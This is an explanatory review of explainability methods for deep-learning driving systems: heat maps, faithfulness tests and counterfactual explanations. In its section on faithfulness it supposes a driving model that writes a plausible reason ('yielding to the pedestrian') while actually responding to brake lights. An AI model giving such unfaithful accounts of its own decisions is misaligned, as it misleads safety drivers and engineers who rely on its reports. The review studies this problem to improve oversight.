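# Explaining the decisions of deep learning in automated driving: methods, faithfulness and justified trust

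## How learned driving systems decide, and what counts as explaining a decision

Automated driving systems steer, brake and accelerate a car with little or no help from a human driver. Most current ones rely on deep neural networks, programs with millions or billions of numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs resemble good driving. No engineer writes the rule by which such a network brakes for a pedestrian, and nobody can read it directly from the parameters. Explainable AI researchers try to explain what these networks do in a way people can understand. Such explanations matter in driving because errors can kill. Zablocki (2025) adds in *Explaining vision-based driving models* that developers cannot test every situation and train networks on objectives that differ from the goals of real driving.

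The first automated cars chained together separate programs for seeing, planning and steering. In 2016, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a single network to turn raw camera pixels into steering commands, and similar designs have since spread through research and industry. Driving models that use language came later. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), these models first described scenes and answered questions about them, while more recent ones write out reasoning before they act.

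### Three designs at a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a car is moving at 6 meters per second, about 22 km/h, toward a painted crossing that begins 10 meters beyond its front bumper. A woman steps off the curb on the right, and another car in the next lane is already braking. The first car should stop, and any of the three designs below may well stop it, but they differ in how much an observer can find out about why it stopped.

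In a modular pipeline, separate programs pass results to one another. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into perception, planning and prediction, and control. At the crossing, perception turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, including a pedestrian 11 meters ahead who is walking left. Prediction estimates her movement over the next few seconds. The planner, which chooses where the car will go in that time, decides to yield and computes a trajectory, which is a series of timed future positions called waypoints. Control converts the trajectory into brake pressure.

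Engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next. If the car fails to stop, an engineer can check whether the woman was on the object list and, if she was, whether the prediction put her in the car's way. The modules may themselves contain neural networks, so the engineer may learn that the detector missed her without learning why. Dividing the system into modules also hurts performance, because an early error grows as it passes down the chain, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) point out in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

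An end-to-end model is one network that learns to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control command, without separately specified perception and planning modules. Many current ones score candidate trajectories and pick the one with the best total. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner, built for a driving benchmark challenge, that learned to score a fixed vocabulary of 16,384 trajectories. When planning, it can score 8,192 fixed candidates together with 100 new ones that a second network generates for the scene. The scorer encodes the camera image and each candidate as vectors, combines the two, and predicts how the candidate would fare. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes a similar scorer with separate outputs for rule-based measures of safety,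 progress and compliance with traffic rules. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) reduces computation by first scoring paths and speed profiles separately, then combining the best of each and scoring the combinations more finely. At the crossing, a candidate that drives straight on should get a bad collision score, and one that stops short should get a good score.

Without an object list, the system lacks the interface that made module-by-module testing possible. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, therefore read the network's internal activity at the layer just before the scorer, where each candidate trajectory has its own vector and the scene information is already combined. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) examines an earlier internal vector, which combines the intended route, the car's past motion and the visual evidence before any scoring. The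 scores can also be inspected. They explain that the car stopped because driving on had a bad collision score, but not whether that score was bad because of the woman or the other car's brake lights.

The third design is the driving VLA, or vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text and outputs text and a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, has a fixed sequence of inputs and outputs: images from several cameras, the vehicle's recent motion, a written reason, and then 64 waypoints at ten per second. NVIDIA tied the reasons in its training data to a closed set of driving decisions, which includes yielding to a pedestrian. At the crossing, such a model might write that it will stop to yield to the pedestrian, and then output a trajectory that stops. This text is the model's stated reasoning, also called its chain of thought.

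An observer can now inspect the images, the internal activity, the sentence and the trajectory. In a modular pipeline, the planner's only information about the woman comes from the object list. The part of a driving VLA that produces the trajectory usually receives the visual information as well as the sentence, and in some systems it does not receive the sentence at all. The car can therefore stop correctly even when the sentence has no effect on the trajectory, so the sentence should not be treated as equivalent to the object list.

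### Kinds of explanation

Surveys of the field classify explanations by origin and by scope. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a network that was not trained to explain itself, for instance a heat map of the image regions that most affected the braking. An intrinsic explanation is produced by the model as part of its design, such as the sentence a driving VLA generates to explain its action. In scope, a local explanation covers one decision, such as this stop at this crossing, while a global explanation covers the whole model. An example of a global explanation would be that the planner brakes for people only when they stand on painted stripes. Kuznietsov and colleagues add an intermediate level for groups of cases, such as all crossings at night. A safety engineer would most like to have global explanations, but Atakishiyev and colleagues found only one example in end-to-end driving.

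The label "intrinsic" is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. Kuznietsov and colleagues call methods that explain from within generally more trustworthy, but they mean systems built at least partly from readable symbols and rules. They warn that an added output that merely has the form of an explanation may not reflect the causal chain behind the decision. A VLA's sentence is such an output. Zablocki, who develops post-hoc methods, goes further and rates driving models that are explainable by design as highly interpretable but not faithful.

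### Faithful and merely plausible

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations comes from language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate these two properties, which researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the decision, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

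In the crossing example, the network could give a plausible explanation that misstates why it stopped. Suppose that in the training recordings, cars in the next lane nearly always braked when someone was crossing, and the network learned to slow down for their brake lights. Suppose it also learned from human-written examples to mention pedestrians whenever it slows down near a crossing. It now stops and writes that it is yielding to the pedestrian. There is a pedestrian, and a careful human driver would have given the same reason, but the network was responding to the brake lights. If the next lane were empty, the car might not stop for the pedestrian.

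Neither a passenger nor an expert could tell whether a written explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against using user performance as a test. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers. Explanations that help drivers supervise a car better are valuable, but they need not be faithful.

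Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it differs from how the network actually decides. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. There is no settled way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use proxy measures that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

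### Why interventions are the main test

Counting how often the text mentions a pedestrian, even over thousands of stops, would not show whether the sentence is true. In the case just described, pedestrians, stripes and braking vehicles nearby occur together, so an explanation that names any one of them will match the car's behavior whichever of them the network depends on. The count would be almost perfect even if the network ignored pedestrians, and more recordings of the same kind would not change that.

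An intervention helps here, which means changing one thing on purpose and measuring how the decision changes. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) treats a model's own explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis. If the car stops because of the woman, it should drive on when she is erased from the image and the stripes and brake lights are left in place. Atakishiyev and colleagues show a case in which removing a pedestrian from the image changes a driving model's output from "Stop" to "Go".

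Researchers can intervene at other points too. Motzkus and Bernhard suppress single features inside a planner and found that suppressing features linked to errors improved the driving scores, which is evidence that those features causally affect its driving. Manalu and colleagues keep the images unchanged and rewrite the sentence.

Interventions in different places test different dependencies. If erasing the woman from the scene changes both the text and the trajectory, then both depend on her. The trajectory may still not depend on the text, because she could affect each separately. Testing whether it does requires changing the text while keeping the scene the same.

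Interventions can mislead as well. Erasing a vehicle from an image may leave the red glow of its taillights on the road, so Manalu and colleagues discarded edits with such traces. A model may react to any change of wording, so the effect of rewriting a reason needs to be compared with the effect of a paraphrase that keeps its meaning. An object can also matter even if erasing it has no effect. If the network would stop for either the woman or the brake lights, it will still stop when only the woman is erased.

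### Measuring a change in the plan

For a model that outputs "Stop" or "Go", a change is easy to see. For a trajectory one needs a distance, and the usual one is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in meters between matching waypoints of two trajectories. With H waypoints, w₁ to w_H in one trajectory and v₁ to v_H in the other,

ADE = (‖w₁ − v₁‖ + … + ‖w_H − v_H‖) / H.

At the crossing, a human driver who brakes evenly from 6 meters per second can stop in three seconds, one meter short of the stripes. Here are that drive and two plans, as distances covered by the front bumper:

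| Time | Human driver | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| 2 s | 8 m | 6 m | 9 m |
| 3 s | 9 m | 7 m | 13 m |

Plan A differs from the human drive by 1, 2 and 2 meters, and Plan B by 0, 1 and 4 meters. Both have an average displacement error (ADE) of 5/3, or about 1.67 meters, even though Plan A stops early and Plan B drives over the crosswalk in front of the woman. ADE measures only the distance between plans, so it can't be used to tell which one is safer.

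Developers mostly use ADE to compare a plan with a recorded human drive. Manalu and colleagues use it to compare two plans from the same model, before and after an intervention. A large value then means the intervention changed the planned path a lot, but it does not measure whether either plan was good.

Open-loop testing compares plans with recorded drives, so the plan never moves the car. In closed-loop testing, the plan moves the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the next plan must start from wherever the car ends up. Suppose a planner always aims half a meter too far for the coming second. Tested open-loop at three successive moments, it starts each time from the human driver's actual position, and its error is half a meter each time. Tested closed-loop, it starts each second from its own last position. If the errors simply add up, the bumper stops at 10.5 meters, half a meter onto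 the stripes. The woman may also react to the car, which a recording cannot show. An explanation tested only open-loop therefore explains plans, and the driving that would follow from them may differ. *Alpamayo-R1* reports both distances from recorded drives and simulated runs in which the car left the road 35 percent less often than with a version that outputs only trajectories.

### Who wants an explanation

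*Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey, sorts the people concerned by whether they develop, use or regulate the vehicles. They want different things.

Engineers want to find and repair faults. Motzkus and Bernhard write that, without explanations, engineers repeatedly collect new data and retrain, guided mainly by best guesses. An engineer who knew that the car at the crossing depended on brake lights could collect scenes with an empty next lane. A plausible but false explanation would lead the same engineer to collect the wrong data.

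Safety drivers, who sit ready to take over, have only seconds to respond, so an explanation for them has to be brief and arrive early. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given four seconds of warning reacted faster than people given seven, but took over less well.

Passengers mostly want to know what the car is doing and whether to worry, though a display may also help them step in. In one test, security researchers put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85 and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message giving the limit as 85 mph could have prompted someone on board to intervene. That message would be useful because it would faithfully report the misreading and so sound wrong to a passenger, while a more plausible message about keeping up with traffic would have hidden the fault.

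Crash investigators need explanations after the event. Researchers in London and Munich devised the "Molly problem" for them, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that a log of actions paired with accurate explanations may be the only way to establish what happened. These explanations must be faithful to how the car made its decisions, because explanations that are merely plausible could clear a faulty car or blame the girl.

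Explanations also affect how much people inside the car trust it. Trust is a person's expectation that the car will cope in a situation where they could be harmed if it does not. Reliance is whether the person leaves the system in charge or takes over. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence and is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Researchers also call this match calibration. Kuznietsov and colleagues hope that explanations will bring users' trust into line with what the car can do. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can have the opposite effect. Suppose a safety driver has read twenty times that the car is yielding to a pedestrian, when it was actually responding to traffic in the next lane. The driver then has little reason to be ready to brake when the next lane is empty.

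## Heat maps of the image regions behind a decision

A heat map, also called a saliency map or an attribution map, overlays the camera image with bright colors on the regions that mattered most to the network's output. At the pedestrian crossing, an engineer would want to know whether the bright patch lies on the woman or on the brake lights in the next lane. Most heat maps are post-hoc explanations, and each one covers a single decision. They are easy to compute, but the methods define "mattered" differently, so the same network and image can yield different maps.

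### Ways to compute a map

Most of the methods start from one number S that the network outputs for an image x, such as a steering angle. The gradient method measures how much S would change if pixel i became slightly brighter:

gradientᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Software computes these derivatives for all pixels in a single backward pass through the network. They describe only the effect of tiny changes. If a lane line is already clear enough to fix the steering angle, making it slightly fainter doesn't change the angle, so its gradient is zero even though the network depends on it. Researchers call this saturation. Gradient maps also tend to look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image with random noise added.

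Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gets around saturation by starting from a baseline image b, often all black, and fading in the real image. It accumulates the gradients along the way, with α running from 0 (baseline) to 1 (real image):

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The values for all pixels add up to the difference between S for the real image and S for the baseline, a property called completeness. The first factor is zero wherever a pixel equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black tire gets no heat however much the network depends on it.

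*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. If Aₖ(i,j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i,j) and Z is the number of cells, then

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i,j)

heat map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

The weight wₖ is the average effect of feature map k on the output. Grad-CAM takes the weighted sum of the feature maps and sets negative totals to zero. This suits a classifier, where only evidence for the chosen class matters. In a steering network, where S might be the steering angle in degrees to the left, removing negative totals hides the regions that shift the steering to the right.

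Occlusion requires no access to the inside of the network. It covers a region r, runs the network again and records the change:

occlusionᵣ = S(x) − S(x with r covered)

This takes one run per region. *RISE* (2018) instead repeatedly covers random parts of the image and gives heat to the pixels that were visible when the output stayed high.

Some networks also compute attention weights as they run, and a developer can simply display them. The network gives each image location i a score eᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

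aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

An attention layer assigns a weight to each image location, multiplies the features there by that weight and passes them on. A large weight means much of the information from that location goes forward, but later layers may ignore it. Because the weights always add up to one, some regions will have large weights even when nothing in the image affects the output.

### One steering angle, three maps

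Suppose a very small network steers left around a bend using three image regions: the left lane line L, the right lane line R and a parked car C on the right. Each has a value from 0 (invisible) to 1 (clear), and the steering angle, in degrees to the left, is

S = 4 × min(L + R, 1) + C.

The two lines together contribute at most 4 degrees, and once L + R reaches 1, more paint adds nothing. In this image the left line is clear (1), the right line is half worn away (0.5) and the parked car is clear (1), so the network steers 5 degrees to the left. With a blank region counting as 0, the methods give these values:

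| Region | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left line | 0 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Right line | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Parked car | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is zero for both lines because L + R is 1.5, past the point where more paint changes the angle. Covering the left line leaves only the worn one and lowers the angle to 3 degrees. Covering the right line changes nothing, since the left line is enough alone. For integrated gradients, L + R reaches its limit two-thirds of the way through the fade-in, so the left line gets 1 × 4 × 2/3, the right line gets half of that, and the column adds up to the full 5 degrees.

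An engineer with only the gradient map would conclude that this network bases its steering on the parked car, but covering both lines at once removes 4 of the 5 degrees. All the columns are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, occlusion measures the effect of removing one region alone, and integrated gradients divides the whole angle among the regions.

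### Detectors and planners

An object detector outputs boxes with labels and confidences, so making a heat map requires reducing these to one number. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) uses the similarity between the original detection and what the detector outputs when part of the image is covered. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes a score of this kind, which multiplies the overlap of the old and new boxes by the ratio of new to old confidence. If covering a woman's legs leaves a box that overlaps the original by half, and the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Such a map explains why the detector drew a box around her, but not why the car braked.

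For planners the output is a trajectory, often computed from several cameras. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, divide six camera images into small patches and look for a set of patches K that accounts for the plan. If y is the plan made from the full images, they compute

keep(K) = −‖y(only K visible) − y‖

remove(K) = ‖y(K covered) − y‖

and search for patches that make a weighted sum of the two as large as possible. They need both terms. A set that reproduces the plan when kept, but whose removal does little, may be redundant background. If removing a set changes the plan but the set cannot reproduce it, its removal may simply have disturbed the network. Because a planner is slow to run, they first rank groups of neighboring patches and then the patches within each group.

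### Early tests on steering networks

One of the first tests of a driving heat map used a network, later named PilotNet, that NVIDIA's engineers trained in 2016 to steer from camera pixels. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) averaged the feature maps in each of the network's five convolutional layers. They enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. A pixel is bright only if the network was active there at every level. The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars, and on a road without markings they highlighted parked cars. A nearly horizontal line of a crosswalk stayed dark, which makes sense for a network that only steers.

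To check the maps, Bojarski and colleagues split each image into the highlighted regions, widened by 30 pixels, and everything else. They shifted one part sideways and left the other in place. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted part changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the rest had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions contained most of what PilotNet used to steer. It is weaker evidence for the method that found them, because the experiment did not compare them with an equally large area chosen more simply, such as by marking every strong edge.

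In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested attention weights in a steering network with an attention layer over a 10 by 20 grid of locations. The network drove about as accurately as one without that layer, with an average steering error on one dataset of between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, against 2.54. They expected the attention map to include regions with no influence on the steering, because the network has to pass on anything that could matter before later layers can determine whether it does. For example, it might attend to bushes because road signs often stand in that part of the image.

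They therefore grouped the attended points into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn, ran the network again and kept only those whose removal affected the output. This discarded 62 percent of the blobs on one dataset and 58 percent on another, so a passenger looking at the raw attention map would have seen more irrelevant regions than relevant ones. However, because the filter tests one blob at a time, it would also discard the worn right-hand line in the example above, which the network does use when the left line is missing. Some of the discarded blobs may likewise have been regions the network uses only when another is missing.

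Not all attention-based driving models have been tested this way. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) present a model that chooses among four actions and 21 reasons. Their new score counts how often both the action and the reason match the dataset's labels, so it measures how plausible the reasons are rather than how faithful they are.

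### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the trained network at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what a network learned should change a lot when the weights are randomized. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 percent of the labels, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

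Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random.

After Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients maps looked much the same as before, with a bird's outline still visible. This is because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the map retains features of the image. But the signs of the map's values, which distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it, were scrambled almost as soon as randomization began. The team also ran an ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained network, and got images strikingly similar to some of the heat maps.

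Driving heat maps are hard to judge by eye because lane lines, curbs and cars have strong edges and are also what a good driver looks at. An edge detector would therefore produce a plausible explanation for almost any driving network. The PilotNet maps have a related weakness. They use only the convolutional layers, although three further layers turn the features into a steering command. Randomizing those three layers would ruin the steering without changing the map.

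Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map may still highlight the wrong regions. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the correct label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both randomization tests to object detectors.

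### Deleting and inserting pixels

A more direct test removes the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and measures how the output changes. *RISE* introduced two versions that are now standard. The deletion test removes the image's pixels from most to least important, and the insertion test adds them in the same order to an empty or blurred image. The score for each test is the area under the curve of the output against the share of pixels changed. A good map should have a small deletion area, because the output drops quickly, and a large insertion area, because the output recovers quickly.

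Here are the results of both tests on the three maps of the small steering network. Each area is a fraction of the largest possible area. Where the gradient map has a tie, the left line goes first.

| Map | Order | Angle during deletion | Area | Angle during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | car, left, right | 5, 4, 2, 0 | 0.57 | 0, 1, 5, 5 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion | left, car, right | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 4, 5, 5 | 0.77 |
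| Integrated gradients | left, right, car | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0, 4, 4, 5 | 0.70 |

The gradient map does worst on both tests. Integrated gradients does best on deletion because it removes both lines before the car, while occlusion does best on insertion because adding the right line after the left one gains nothing.

Conflicts like this also occur with real networks. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion favors maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion favors maps that are more spread out. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) wrote ten measures of faithfulness in a common notation and noted that such measures often give conflicting results. If a developer reports only one measure, that choice may have determined which explanation method scored best.

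### Images the network has never seen

Covering pixels creates images unlike any in the training data. A driving network is trained on empty roads and roads with pedestrians, but not on roads with a gray hole in the shape of a pedestrian. If the car's plan changes, the cause may be the missing pedestrian or the hole itself. Integrated gradients and occlusion have the same problem, because they also run the network on dimmed or partly covered images.

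One reply is to rely more on deletion than on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* points out that deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it for the first few steps, while insertion starts from something like a black rectangle. Another reply is the remove and retrain (ROAR) test, which retrains the network on images with the pixels removed, so that images with missing pixels resemble its training data.

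Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that retraining has a flaw, because the shape of the holes can reveal the answer. If a network has to classify whether an object is on the left or the right, and the tester removes the object because a good heat map highlights it, the retrained network can use the position of the hole instead. Its accuracy does not drop, so the good map gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues also trained a classifier on the masks alone. On a standard set of small photographs, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the full images.

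Their solution, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the holes hard to detect. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise:

x = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbors) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbors) + noise

Where neighboring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations together. It then measures the original network's accuracy, without retraining, as more of the important pixels are removed.

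Rong and colleagues ranked eight heat-map methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed color, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.58. Retraining then made little difference to the rankings, so testers could skip it and cut the computing time for one method from over an hour to about half a minute.

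ROAD only partly resolves the objection. A smooth smudge where the woman stood is less strange than a gray hole, but it is still not an empty crossing. Removing objects realistically requires the image editors covered in the next section. ROAD scores also depend on the tester's choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which examines such tests on medical scans, lists the size of the removed patches, how they are filled, and whether the score follows the class the network predicted or the correct one.

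### Pruned traffic-sign classifiers

Changing how a network is trained might make its heat maps more reliable. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on traffic-sign classifiers, using LISA, which has 7,855 American signs in 47 classes, and GTSRB, which has more than 50,000 images of German signs in 43 classes. They compared normal training, adversarial training (also training on images altered to fool the network) and pruning (deleting 10 to 20 percent of the network's weights or units). They computed gradient, integrated-gradients and SmoothGrad maps for each network and scored them with ROAD.

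On LISA, removing the highlighted pixels reduced accuracy faster for nearly all the pruned networks than for the normally trained one. Suwal and colleagues took this to mean that the pruned networks' maps were more faithful. Pruning lowered the share of signs classified correctly from 97.6 percent to between 91.3 and 95.4 percent.

They conclude that pruning consistently improves explanations, but their results are less uniform. On the German signs, the gradient-map curves of the normal and pruned networks overlapped. With a different network design on LISA, the adversarially trained network had the steepest early drop for gradient maps. The maps of pruned networks also looked cleaner and more focused, but a numerical measure of how concentrated they were was almost unchanged or worse.

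ROAD curves are also hard to compare across networks, because a steeper drop could mean either that the map found the right pixels or that the pruned network is more sensitive to any missing pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) makes a similar point about deletion and insertion, where researchers can compare the raw curves of different models only if the models' confidence scores mean the same thing. Removing random pixels from each network's input and subtracting the resulting drop would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does so, the study is only a reason to try pruning. It also concerns sign recognition, so we don't know from it whether pruning would improve a planner's maps.

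### Testing the maps of current planners

Yang and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on three end-to-end planners, using 1,000 samples of recorded driving and the distance between plans in place of a class probability. On the planner UniAD, their search had a deletion score of 0.154 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for *RISE* and 0.153 for a slower, more thorough search. On insertion, where higher is better, their search scored 0.776, closer to *RISE* (0.735) than to the thorough search (0.876). Some of the advantage over *RISE* is built in, because both searches look for patches whose removal or retention has a large effect on the plan, and the tests then measure nearly the same thing with the same kind of masking.

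They also used the heat maps to predict whether a planned path would hit something, without anyone having to look at the maps. A plan that depends on a few small regions should be fragile, so they based the predictions on three measures of how concentrated each map was across the images, within each camera and between cameras. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored about 0.77 for all three planners, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for predictions based on the number and layout of objects in the scene. The result held on scenes they had not used to fit the predictor. With *RISE* maps, the scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.73.

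These tests were open-loop, so a "collision" means that a plan overlapped a recorded object. A statistic can also predict errors even if the map is not faithful. The method is currently too slow to give warnings on the road, since one map takes three to 21 minutes, depending on the planner.

Heat maps have been tested less on driving VLAs. Developers build them on general vision-language models, and *Saliency-R1* (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on one of those models, using 1,000 images from each of three non-driving datasets. Its own method did as well as or better than Grad-CAM and raw attention weights.

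In *TuringPAI* (2026), the carmaker XPeng applied integrated gradients to the planned trajectory of a driving VLA with seven cameras. The company wanted to check whether compressing the visual input had removed important cues. In a daytime left turn, the maps of the compressed and uncompressed versions both highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a night scene, both highlighted the traffic light and parts of the vehicle in front, with weaker values in the dark surroundings. XPeng compared the maps by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues found this kind of inspection misleading for integrated gradients. If the baseline was black, the formula alone would make dark areas faint. The maps are consistent with a model that relies on the right cues, but they would need a deletion or randomization test to count as evidence of this.

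### Where, but not what or how

Suppose a heat map passes every test and highlights the woman at the crossing but not the brake lights. The engineer then knows which part of the image affected the plan, but not what the network detected there. It may have detected a pedestrian about to cross, an obstacle of a certain height, or only that something was hiding the painted stripes. These possibilities would lead to different behavior if she were standing still, pushing a bicycle, or crossing where there are no stripes. As Zablocki notes, a person still has to interpret the map. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by computing a map for a single internal feature of the network instead of its final output.

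A heat map also leaves out how the network combined the regions. Take a second steering network that computes

S = (8/3) × (L + R) + C.

The second network also steers 5 degrees to the left on the same image, and integrated gradients gives it the same map as the first: 2.67 for the left line, 1.33 for the right line and 1 for the parked car. But if the right line wears away completely, the first network still steers 5 degrees, while the second steers only 3.67 and runs wide in the bend.

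## Changing the scene to find what would change the decision

The two steering networks had identical heat maps but responded differently when the right lane line was worn away. Counterfactual explanations build on this kind of test by giving the smallest realistic change to an input that would make a model decide differently. Zablocki gives the example of a rejected loan, where the applicant would have needed a salary $500 a month higher and three months of credit card bills paid on time. For a car that stops at a crossing, the explanation might be an image of the same street without the woman, or with the brake lights in the next lane switched off. Unlike a heat map, either image shows what about the region mattered.

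### Causal confusion

Networks that learn by copying human drivers can easily pick up the wrong cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network whose camera sees the dashboard as well as the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recorded drives, where the light reliably predicts braking. But on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered, the network learns to respond to the pedestrian and drives well. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that only accompanies the driver's action as its cause.

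The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control tasks and video games by letting networks see the previous action. The networks still predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly, but when they took control, they needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. The team also cites a driving experiment in a near-photorealistic video game, where a network that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one without it. When driving, it went about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for the version in which the previous action is the misleading cue.

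Only an intervention would reveal the mistake, such as switching the light on or off separately and seeing whether the decision changes.

### Searching for the smallest change

Let x₀ be the original image, M the driving model and y the decision it did not make. A basic search looks for the image x that minimizes

decision loss(M(x), y) + λ × distance(x, x₀)

The decision loss is large while the model still makes its original decision, and the distance grows as x moves away from the original scene. The number λ is the weight on the distance.

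If the search can change any pixel, it usually finds an adversarial example, a pattern of changes too small for a person to see that still flips the decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They differ in whether the change means anything to a person.

The usual remedy is to search only among realistic images. A generator G is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. If z₀ is the code that reproduces the original, the search now minimizes

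decision loss(M(G(z)), y) + λ × distance(z, z₀)

At each step, software computes how the total would change with each number in z and adjusts z slightly. The generator and the driving model stay fixed. Because G has learned to draw images like those in its training data, the search is limited to changes such as a different traffic light color.

Many newer methods use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise. The standard procedure, described in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026), is to add noise to the original image until its details disappear, then remove the noise in steps while steering the image toward the other decision. One early method needed about 1,800 steps per explanation. The paper's method needs only one pass of noise removal, but it was tested on portraits, which are much simpler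 than street scenes.

### STEEX: changing how things look

In *STEEX* (2022), Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues at the car-parts maker Valeo applied this search to driving scenes. One network labels each pixel as one of 20 categories, such as road, car or tree. An encoder then produces a separate code for each category's appearance, and the generator redraws the scene from the labels and codes. The search adjusts the codes for 100 steps but keeps the labels fixed, so a car can change color but can't move. An engineer can also restrict the search to chosen categories, such as traffic lights.

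Jacob and colleagues explained a classifier that decides from a single image whether the car can move forward or should stop or slow down. Their search flipped more than 99.5 percent of decisions, both for this classifier and for four others that classified faces. Many of the changes were sensible, such as a red light turning green or the brake lights of the car ahead going out. In one scene both changed together, so they repeated the search with only the traffic light free to change. This flipped the decision to "move forward", even though a stopped car was still blocking the way.

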